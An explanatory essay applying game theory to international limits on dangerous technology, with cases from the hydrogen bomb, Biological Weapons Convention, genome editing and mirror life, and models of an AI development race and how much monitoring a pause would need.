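# Agreed Limits on Dangerous Technology: Can They Be Stable, or Do They Need Permanent Monitoring?

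## What would it mean for a limit on dangerous technology to be stable?

States sometimes agree not to build, test or use a weapon they could have. Such agreements have covered battleships, nuclear tests, poison gas and blinding lasers, and researchers now ask whether a similar one could cover the most advanced artificial intelligence. A limit is hardest to sustain when the technology would give its first owner decisive power over everyone else. Each party may sincerely prefer that nobody builds it, but each would gain most by being the only one that does. Arms control specialists and game theorists have long asked whether a limit can last under those conditions and what it takes to maintain one.

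The American debate over the hydrogen bomb raised most of the questions about whether a limit on dangerous technology can be stable. In 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic bomb test, which ended the American monopoly. That October the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build a "super", a bomb hundreds of times more powerful. No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) endorsed the effort, although the committee gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to join in a pledge, which they thought could work "even without control machinery". They reasoned that nobody could be confident of such a bomb without test explosions,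 which other countries could probably detect from a distance, and that the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to hit back if someone broke the pledge.

President Truman rejected the committee's advice in January 1950, and the United States never proposed the pledge to the Soviet Union. Scientists in both countries justified their work by the danger that the other would get a monopoly. According to Physics Today, the race ended about five years later in a rough tie.

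### Four payoffs

Even if both governments would rather have had no hydrogen bombs than two arsenals of them, as Fermi and Rabi hoped, that preference alone would not make restraint last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible pause in AI development, labels four payoffs a party can receive. T is the payoff from an unanswered breakout, in which the party builds and the other side does not respond. C is the payoff from mutual restraint, and R is the payoff from a race. S is the payoff from holding back while the other side pulls ahead. The numbers below are arbitrary, and for now only their order matters.

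| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| A party that holds back gets | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| A party that builds gets | T = 5 | R = 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium with these payoffs. A government that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by building. If it expects the rival to build, it gets 1 by building too and 0 by holding back. Building gives the higher payoff in either case, so both build and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. The race is an equilibrium, because a party that drops out alone falls from 1 to 0.

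If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, a party facing a restrained rival prefers restraint, which yields 3, to building, which yields 2. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium. Such a limit is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, even without inspection or threat of punishment. But a race is still possible, because a party that expects the other to build still does better by building. Even a self-enforcing limit can therefore fail if one party fears that the other will build.

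"Stable" here is weaker than "permanent", because payoffs change. It also differs from the usual meaning in arms control. *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, by Jervis, describes the field's main concern since 1960 as crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. Two countries could keep an agreement and still have forces that make striking first attractive to both.

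Stability depends heavily on how large T is, and so on whether the forbidden technology gives its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will without the others being able to answer. The majority of the General Advisory Committee did not think the hydrogen bomb would. They argued that if the Soviet Union used one, reprisals with atomic bombs would be about as effective as reprisals with hydrogen bombs. On that view, a Soviet breakout would have been alarming but worth far less than 5. The argument relies on weapons the United States already had, so it would not apply if all weapons were abolished. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005), warned that cheating may matter more in a world with few arms, where a small advantage counts for more.

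A country that gets ahead by cheating can also fall behind again. In one of Gan's simulations, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and the country that is behind cheats from the first day. It overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at about month 40. The cheater's temporary lead is decisive only if the cheater can use it to do something irreversible.

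### Cooperation between enemies

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) starts from the possibility of agreements between governments that are preparing to fight each other. The book defines arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to reduce the political and economic costs of being ready for it. This definition requires neither a treaty nor a reduction in weapons. Egel and Vaynman (2021) complain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that analysts readily quote it and then fail to apply it.

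A limit can be stable without trust. Two governments that hate each other can still share an interest in avoiding a war, or an arms race in which each side's purchases cancel out the other's. In his 1960 essay, Schelling wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and he suspected that pretending to trust each other would make it harder for the two sides to see it. On his account, a limit holds because both sides expect that each will abstain only if the other does. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. Neither government had signed anything or had any right to inspect the other, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Schelling granted that such an arrangement was tentative, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

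The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, seems less sure that arms control can work without trust. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) lists some measure of trust among the requirements, and adds that trust is hardest to find in the intense rivalries that most need limits. CNAS's disagreement with Egel and Vaynman is mostly about the word "trust," since neither view requires anyone to believe that a rival is honest. CNAS means a confidence that monitoring might create. Egel and Vaynman deny that arms control ever rested on blind trust, but they say a state needs grounds for thinking that the other side sees a benefit in the deal.

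A signature, however, is poor evidence that both sides prefer mutual restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* documents that states also negotiate limits to gain an advantage. In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain pressed Japan to accept a ratio of six to their ten. Japan and Germany both later cheated on their naval commitments.

### Watching, judging and answering

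If T really is 5, common interest alone will not keep the limit stable. The danger is breakout, which means leaving the limit, openly or in secret, to gain the advantage it forbids. Discussions of how to prevent breakout tend to use "verification" for everything, so it helps to separate the different things the term covers.

Monitoring means collecting information on what the parties do, through inspectors, sensors, satellites or spies. Verification means judging from that information whether a party is complying. Ifft notes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that governments make this judgment at the political level. An inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but does not declare a "violation". Enforcement is what the other parties do to a party they find cheating.

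Enforcement between great powers is usually crude. Egel and Vaynman note that the basic punishment for cheating is to stop complying oneself, most often by formally leaving the treaty. In the table, this cuts the cheater's payoff from 5 to 1 and raises the other party's from 0 to 1. A would-be cheater should therefore take the threat seriously, because the injured party would gain by carrying it out. The drawback is that the punishment also ends the limit. Some newer agreements try to avoid this. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let the other parties restore sanctions if Iran cheated, and lift them again if it resumed complying, without anyone having to withdraw.

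All of this has to happen within the response window, which is the time between the start of a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. Fermi and Rabi in effect claimed that this window was comfortably long for the hydrogen bomb, because a rival would have to test it, the test would reveal the programme, and the United States already had the means to respond. Their pledge would have been a monitored limit rather than a strictly self-enforcing one, since it relied on instruments that could detect a test and on the threat of atomic retaliation, but it would not have needed inspectors.

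Latency, the ability to quickly build a forbidden technology one does not currently have, can make the window much shorter. A government may develop this ability on purpose. Ifft describes the worry that a country could use a legal civilian nuclear programme to get most of the way to a bomb, then withdraw from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and finish the job. Latency may also be a by-product of other industry. Ifft reckons that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons. Treaties cannot eliminate latency entirely, because part of it is knowledge. Schelling and Halperin wrote, in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), that humanity's capability for self-destruction "cannot be eradicated".

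But latency can also help the honest party, because the ability to rebuild quickly lets it respond quickly to a violation. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Ifft reports that American negotiators wanted this partly because preparations might let a state withdraw and test at short notice if it had to.

### What can become of a limit

People who argue over whether a limit "works" often have different outcomes in mind. The best outcome is a self-enforcing limit, and the ban on lasers that permanently blind soldiers may be one. It has held well so far, which CNAS attributes partly to how little the ban takes away, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Like this ban, many of the historical successes concern weapons of modest military value, where T was never far above C, so they are weak evidence about a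 technology that could decide a contest.

A limit that holds only under monitoring looks the same from outside as a self-enforcing one, since in both cases nobody builds the technology. If the monitoring stopped, parties to a self-enforcing limit would carry on as before, while parties to a monitored one would begin to wonder what the others were doing, and then to hedge. CNAS expects that weapons a state can develop in secret, such as nuclear and chemical ones, will sometimes need a formal inspection regime, and thinks ordinary intelligence gathering can be enough for others.

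Some limits collapse into a race or a free-for-all, and not always because of greed. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and at first they held back in wartime. They abandoned this restraint when the rules proved very hard to follow in actual submarine and air operations.

Finally, a limit may hold and yet stop progress well beyond the technology it forbids. Stagnation, a lasting halt in technological progress either in general or in the restricted field, can accompany a self-enforcing limit as easily as a monitored one. Whether it does depends on what else the parties have to give up. The General Advisory Committee said the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications, so a ban on the bomb itself would have deprived civilians of almost nothing. But the committee's report also urged the prompt construction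 of facilities to produce neutrons, which could make both tritium for a hydrogen bomb and uranium-233, a material the committee wanted for civil and military purposes. A ban that extended to neutron production would have blocked both materials. AI is a more extreme case, because it has many civilian uses and much of its development takes place outside the military.

### Three questions

Stagnation aside, the likely outcome depends first on whether a party wants to cheat if the others comply, which means comparing T with C. If C is larger, the limit is self-enforcing and the parties need to worry mainly about panic.

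If T is larger, monitoring can deter cheating only if it detects the cheating within the response window and the other side would really carry out its response. A party that is sure of both compares 3 with 1 and complies, but a party that expects to finish before anyone can react is back to comparing 3 with 5.

A monitored limit that satisfies everyone today may become too expensive or too intrusive later, so its stability also depends on whether the monitoring it needs falls, stays level or rises over the years. During the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, someone realised that a cheater could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which made a ban look harder to police than it had a year earlier. Schelling thought negotiators should always expect that sort of surprise. In the 1970s, satellites made monitoring easier by allowing the United States and the Soviet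 Union to check some agreements without sending inspectors. For AI, Gan expects the burden to grow because computing power keeps increasing during a pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up.

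## Can restraint hold when nobody checks?

An agreement that needed no monitoring would cost the least to maintain. With the payoffs used so far (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0), no such agreement can hold if the parties choose only once, because any payoffs in that order make a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does. Signing an agreement or promising restraint does not change the payoffs, and a government that plans to cheat has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest one.

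The figure of 5 applies only if a party that breaks out alone benefits from what it has built, but some technologies might harm their owner along with everyone else. If that danger is large enough, T drops below C, and a party facing a restrained rival prefers to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others will, but would rather leave than wait for the stag alone.

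### When a breakout endangers its author

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in a March 2026 essay that the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) may be a stag hunt. He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence and the other does not, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that you run. If the other country gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what you and your rival would want.

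Carlsmith's figures imply a threshold above which restraint is better, though he doesn't state one. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, sole dominance at 1 and the shared outcome at v. Rushing against a restrained rival is worth 0.5 to it, because it gets an even chance of dominance. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9v, because it gives a 90% chance of the shared outcome. Restraint is better if 0.9v is more than 0.5, so v must be more than about 0.56. A government that thinks a shared world is 70% as good as one it runs alone should therefore hold back as long as its rival does, but it should rush if it thinks a shared world is only half as good.

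To fill in the rest of the table, we add our own assumptions that the shared world is worth 0.7, that a world run by the rival is worth 0.2, and that each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush.

| | The other side holds back | The other side rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A party that holds back gets | C = 0.63 | S = 0.08 |
| A party that rushes gets | T = 0.50 | R = 0.29 |

A government now does best by holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does best by rushing if its rival rushes. Compared with rushing, holding back gains it 0.13 if the rival also holds back and loses it 0.21 if the rival rushes. A government that is unsure about its rival should therefore hold back only if it is at least 62% confident that the rival will too (0.21 divided by the sum of 0.13 and 0.21).

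These results depend heavily on how bad extinction is compared with losing. If life under the rival's rule counts as 0 and extinction as −1, the threshold for v falls from 5/9 to 1/9, and almost any compromise beats rushing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this comparison. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed everything a country would gain by winning. When that harm is great enough, both countries pause. When it is small, both race, and they are most tempted when they are nearly level. In between there is a stag hunt, and also a lopsided case in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while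 the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake.

These calculations depend on the danger each government perceives, and governments may perceive it differently. Suppose the rival in Carlsmith's example believes that rushing alone carries a 20% risk of extinction instead of 50%. It will then hold back only if it values the shared outcome more than 8/9 as much as sole dominance. If it puts the risk at 10%, the same as the risk of going slowly, it will rush if it prefers sole dominance to the shared outcome at all. Carlsmith thinks a rival that doubts the danger altogether can be worse than an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, because it may not want an agreement even if everyone else would keep it.

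Game theorists call that situation, in which each side prefers a race to mutual restraint, deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which a small difference in risk separates deadlock from a dilemma. In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two careful players get 1 each. Over the whole game, two unsafe players can expect 68 each, before allowing for the risk that an unsafe player loses everything, and two careful players can expect 59 each. Both players therefore do better if both are unsafe than if both are careful, unless that risk exceeds about 13%. If one player put the risk at 10% and the other at 20%, they would disagree about whether mutual restraint was better for them.

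### How much trust is enough?

Even if both sides believe in the danger, each must also believe that the other will act on it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma, with the same structure as a stag hunt. They agree with those who want the United States to race to superintelligence that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, but they see that advantage as a reason not to race. A rival that foresaw it might attack the data centres before the project finished. The builder would be as exposed as everyone else if it lost control of a system able to defeat any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow democracy at home. They conclude that informed governments that put survival first should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and that each should hold back if it expects the others to do the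 same.

One analysis concludes that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". In its illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a government that sees more than about an 11% chance of its rival holding back too. Monitoring would mainly serve to establish initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other comply.

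The result here depends mostly on the figure of 10. Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If this government regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, it builds, because a 10% chance of ruin is better than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman reply that the danger of building is much greater than 10% once war and the concentration of power are included. If the danger were 50%, the government would need to be only a little more than 50% sure. How good the monitoring has to be therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think their own project is, and experts disagree widely about that danger.

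Carlsmith points out that fear of a rival can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces that its opponents will surely defect gives them a reason to do so. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Racing to Ruin* with two firms, each of which suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. They start from remarks in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both favoured a pause if all their competitors would pause too, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the version of the model that deals with trust, both firms would rather stop at once if the other does. When trust is low, they still race until disaster strikes. When trust is middling, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. An endless race between two sensible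 firms becomes very unlikely only when trust is high.

Better information does not always help. A firm that will learn quickly whether its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, an improvement in transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can never restart, so their model leaves out the risk that a rival's pause is temporary, which a government would have to consider.

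### What the future can enforce

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if the parties face the same choice again and again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure patience: a payoff one period from now counts δ times as much as the same payoff today. Suppose that each side holds back until the other builds, and from then on builds forever. A party that keeps the limit gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that keeping the limit is at least as good when

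δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the payoffs from the first table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A government that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one has no reason to cheat, even if there are no inspections and no court could punish it. This is the standard argument that enemies can cooperate without a higher authority.

The formula assumes that the victim sees the cheating by the end of the period in which it happens. If the cheater collects T for two periods before anyone notices, the required patience rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and with ten periods it rises to 0.93. If nobody ever notices, no amount of patience is enough. Even without inspectors, the victim can detect cheating in time if the forbidden act is conspicuous, as a nuclear test usually is.

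The other assumption is that the victim can still punish the cheater, which here means pushing it down from 5 to 1. If the cheater's head start lets it keep 2 during the race that follows, the required patience rises to two thirds. If it can keep 3, it loses nothing compared with mutual restraint, and the threat of a race no longer deters it. With a decisive advantage, it keeps the full 5. Carl Shulman and Armstrong argued in a 2011 abstract that countries can punish a violation of a nuclear agreement after the fact, but that a country secretly using AI to speed up its own AI research might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. This need not happen, since the cheater in Gan's simulated pause lost its lead again. But if a party thinks its lead would be permanent, patience gives it no reason to comply and makes that lead more attractive.

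A second model shows how both assumptions can fail at once and what could replace them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also study two firms, but these can speed up, slow down and restart freely. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than the top speed of AI development. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If either does, the chance of a disaster that ruins both firms rises. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

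Now suppose that a firm can hide its progress for a time. If safety advances at half the top speed of development and the firm races in secret for a year, it comes out half a year of full-speed work ahead. Its rival then starts racing too, but both now move at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap. Whether the firms still pace depends on how dangerous racing is:

- When the danger is low, no agreement to pace survives, however short the delay.
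- At middling levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.
- Above a higher threshold, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm whose rival is pacing would not want to race even if the rival never responded.

Above the lower threshold, the danger outweighs what a firm gains when both firms speed up together. Above the upper one, it outweighs even the larger gain from speeding up alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 on their scale, so the danger has to double before secrecy stops mattering, though a race remains possible even above the upper threshold if progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how large the danger is and agree on it, which rules out the problem of a rival who doubts the danger.

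### Paying the laggard to stay out

A leader could also reward its rival for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model two states racing towards a transformative AI, defined as a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows in advance how much research the breakthrough will take. Research costs money, and it sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research on the restricted technology. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

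Both can gain from this. The leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without experimenting itself, and there are fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. But the bargain depends on the size of the lead. In Stafford and Trager's main example, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can help, because they make the leader willing to bargain from further ahead. When they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader refused to share however large its lead.

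A leader that wants its rival to stay out of the race would often do better to share technology than to pay cash. If it pays cash, its lead grows every year until the rival is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this, so it races while it still has a chance. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

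The bargain can also hold when some cheating cannot be observed. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but using its discoveries would reveal the cheating, and so would an accident. If the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research is not worth the expense. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at each scheduled time. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding discoveries.

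*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as its historical case. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. This supports the idea that countries can be persuaded to hold back in exchange for technology, but it is poor evidence that restraint can hold without verification, because those countries also had to accept inspections. In the paper's model, only the laggard holds back, while the leader continues until it has the transformative technology. The bargain therefore offers nothing to a country that fears what the leader will do with it.

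### A treaty without inspectors

The largest trial of restraint without inspections is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because biological weapons seemed unreliable and of little use to a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height in the 1980s Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, and the whole Soviet effort,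 including the military laboratories, may have employed twice as many. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains.

The first strong outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government voiced its suspicions in 1980, but Western scientists argued about the meat story for years. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues settled the matter only in 1994, when they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail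 Gorbachev about it in private, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop.

About fifteen years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. The West kept its independence despite the delay because biological weapons did not cancel out its nuclear arsenal. If the Soviet Union had been hiding a technology that gave it a decisive advantage, fifteen years would have been far too long.

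Distrust also played a part on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind when he toured former American weapons sites in late 1991 and found them abandoned. It is hard to know how many of his superiors shared the belief and how many merely found it convenient. But because the treaty had no inspections, officials who told the truth about their programmes had no way to prove it.

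American conduct is better evidence that limits can hold without checks. The United States did not restart its offensive programme when it began to suspect Soviet cheating, or when Pasechnik confirmed it. American restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint, because the government had decided that it did not need the weapons. The repeated-game threat to answer cheating in kind was therefore weak, and it did not deter the Soviet Union.

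The convention's members have since tried to add verification. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 the members set up a working group to look at compliance and verification again. The convention now has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but still has no inspectorate. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group's meeting in Geneva that the convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow the science (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover AI-enabled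 risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

### Limits that scientists set themselves

Biologists have had more success restraining heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. The technique became much easier after 2012, when researchers developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. No worldwide treaty backed this up. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, already forbade changing the genome of a person's descendants, but China, the United States and Britain, among others, had not joined it, and national laws varied.

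He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, breached the limit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not raised a public alarm. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the trial's paperwork in an online registry and broke the story just before He's own announcement. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child had been born by then, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

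In March 2019 a group of researchers that included two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that year that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. The limit held after its first known violation, with help from courts and ministries. But other violations may have gone undetected, because an edited child looks like any other. The world learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted credit for them.

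In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed a limit on mirror life, which nobody has made yet. The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms. Natural proteins use "left-handed" building blocks and DNA uses "right-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Writing in the journal *Science*, the scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to try to create one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Their proposal still allowed work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

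Some of the signatories gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. A mirror bacterium would threaten its maker as much as anyone else, so this looks like the high-danger case in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in which restraint needs no threat of punishment. But the signatories have not faced much temptation. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and nobody was about to make money from them.

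### Do unchecked limits last only where few people want the thing?

These cases suggest that a limit without monitoring lasts when few people want what it forbids. The idea is hard to test fairly because the absence of a weapon doesn't show that nobody wanted it, so a test needs separate evidence of demand.

Few families need genome editing to avoid passing on a serious genetic disease, because most couples at risk can already have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one. Doctors could largely achieve even He Jiankui's stated aim by other means, since clinics already knew how to help men with HIV father uninfected children. If parents come to want editing for other reasons, the limit on editing embryos will face a harder test. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money for research on it.

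Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case in which great powers had agreed to forgo a potent military technology that had no ready substitute. The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 fits this pattern, because the United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute. But the Soviet Union had them too, and built an enormous biological weapons programme anyway. Having a substitute may make it easier for a government to give up a weapon, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will.

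Even if few parties want a banned technology, that may be too many. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention probably never wanted biological weapons, but that didn't stop the one member that wanted them. A limit can survive a violation like He Jiankui's, which affected three children and gave him no power over anyone, but a ban on a technology that confers a decisive advantage could not survive its first violation. Low average demand for such a technology isn't enough, because every party capable of building it has to be unwilling to do so.

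Fear of the technology itself could in principle produce that unwillingness, as it seems to have done with mirror life. Advanced AI is a harder case, because companies and governments expect to profit from each step towards the point where the danger becomes extreme, and they disagree about where that point is. Carlsmith's two countries would hold back if both believed his numbers and each believed that the other did. Neither can reliably find out what the other believes, so in practice each would have to monitor the other's actions.

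## How good must monitoring be, and why do rivals resist it?

Monitoring does not have to catch every cheat in order to deter cheating. Suppose a government is thinking of breaking out of a limit, and there is a probability p that the other side will notice in time and start building too. The cheater then ends up in a race, which is worth R. Otherwise it gets away with it and collects T. On average, cheating is worth pR + (1 − p)T, while keeping the limit is worth C. Keeping the limit is at least as good when

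p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The same fraction was the minimum patience in the repeated game, where the victim always responded, but one period late. With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the fraction is 50%, so a government that thinks a timely response is 50% likely has no reason to cheat.

If T rises to 41 and nothing else changes, the required probability rises to 38/40, or 95%. Monitoring must be closer to perfect when a breakout brings a more decisive advantage. The highest tolerable chance of escape is (C − R)/(T − R), so it is inversely proportional to T − R, the amount by which an unanswered breakout is worth more than a race. That chance is 50% when the difference is 4, 5% when it is 40 and 0.5% when it is 400.

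Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control, after a simpler example about ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare if the chance of meeting an inspector, multiplied by the fine, is at least the fare. If the fine is thirty times the fare, checking one passenger in thirty is enough. A transport company can therefore make up for having few inspectors by charging a large fine. Governments are less able to do this, because short of war the worst they can usually do to a cheating great power is race against it.

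The probability p depends on timing and response as well as the quality of the instruments. For p to reach 95%, detecting the breakout, detecting it within the response window and then acting must each succeed about 98% of the time. Deterrence also depends on the would-be cheater's own estimate of p, which may be too low.

Inspections can also make cheating less rewarding. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts this effect alongside the chance of detection. A government that has to hide its work may have to use small, scattered facilities and achieve less. If hiding cut T from 41 to 11, the required probability would fall from 95% to 80%.

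### False alarms

Inspectors also report violations that don't exist. If they visit 200 sites a year and wrongly report a problem at 1% of them, they will raise an average of two false alarms a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year that one of the sites hides a violation, and inspectors would spot it nine times out of ten, only about one alarm in 45 would be real.

A government that responded to every alarm by racing would soon destroy the limit. It would also weaken its rival's reason to comply, since the rival could be punished even if it complied. If a false alarm has a 20% chance of starting a race against an honest party, compliance is worth 2.6 instead of 3, and with T = 5 the required probability of detection rises from 50% to 60%.

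Inspectors could check each alarm a second time. If the second check is independent and just as accurate, false alarms fall from two a year to one every fifty years. But the chance of confirming a real violation falls from 90% to 81%, and the second check uses up part of the response window. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a limit that needs a 50% chance of detection, but not for one that needs 95%.

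Avenhaus also finds that if a state always complied, its inspectors would get only false alarms, which harm both sides, so they would be tempted to stop inspecting. The state would then be tempted to cheat. In his model, the inspectors can prevent this by credibly announcing in advance how sensitive their checks will be and accepting just enough false alarms to make compliance worthwhile for the state. This is a reason to write inspections into a treaty instead of leaving governments to decide each year whether they still need them.

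### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate paid too much attention to catching cheats. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences of being caught will outweigh the gains from cheating. He put the point as a question in the title of his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

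*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts that Iklé's own answer was pessimistic. He expected people around the world to forget a violation quickly, and the injured country to have other policies it did not want to put at risk. He also doubted that it would be enough for the injured country to restore the military situation that the agreement had changed, because a cheater could then reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". For a government that finds a race no worse than the limit, R equals C, so the required probability of detection is 100% and no imperfect monitoring can deter it.

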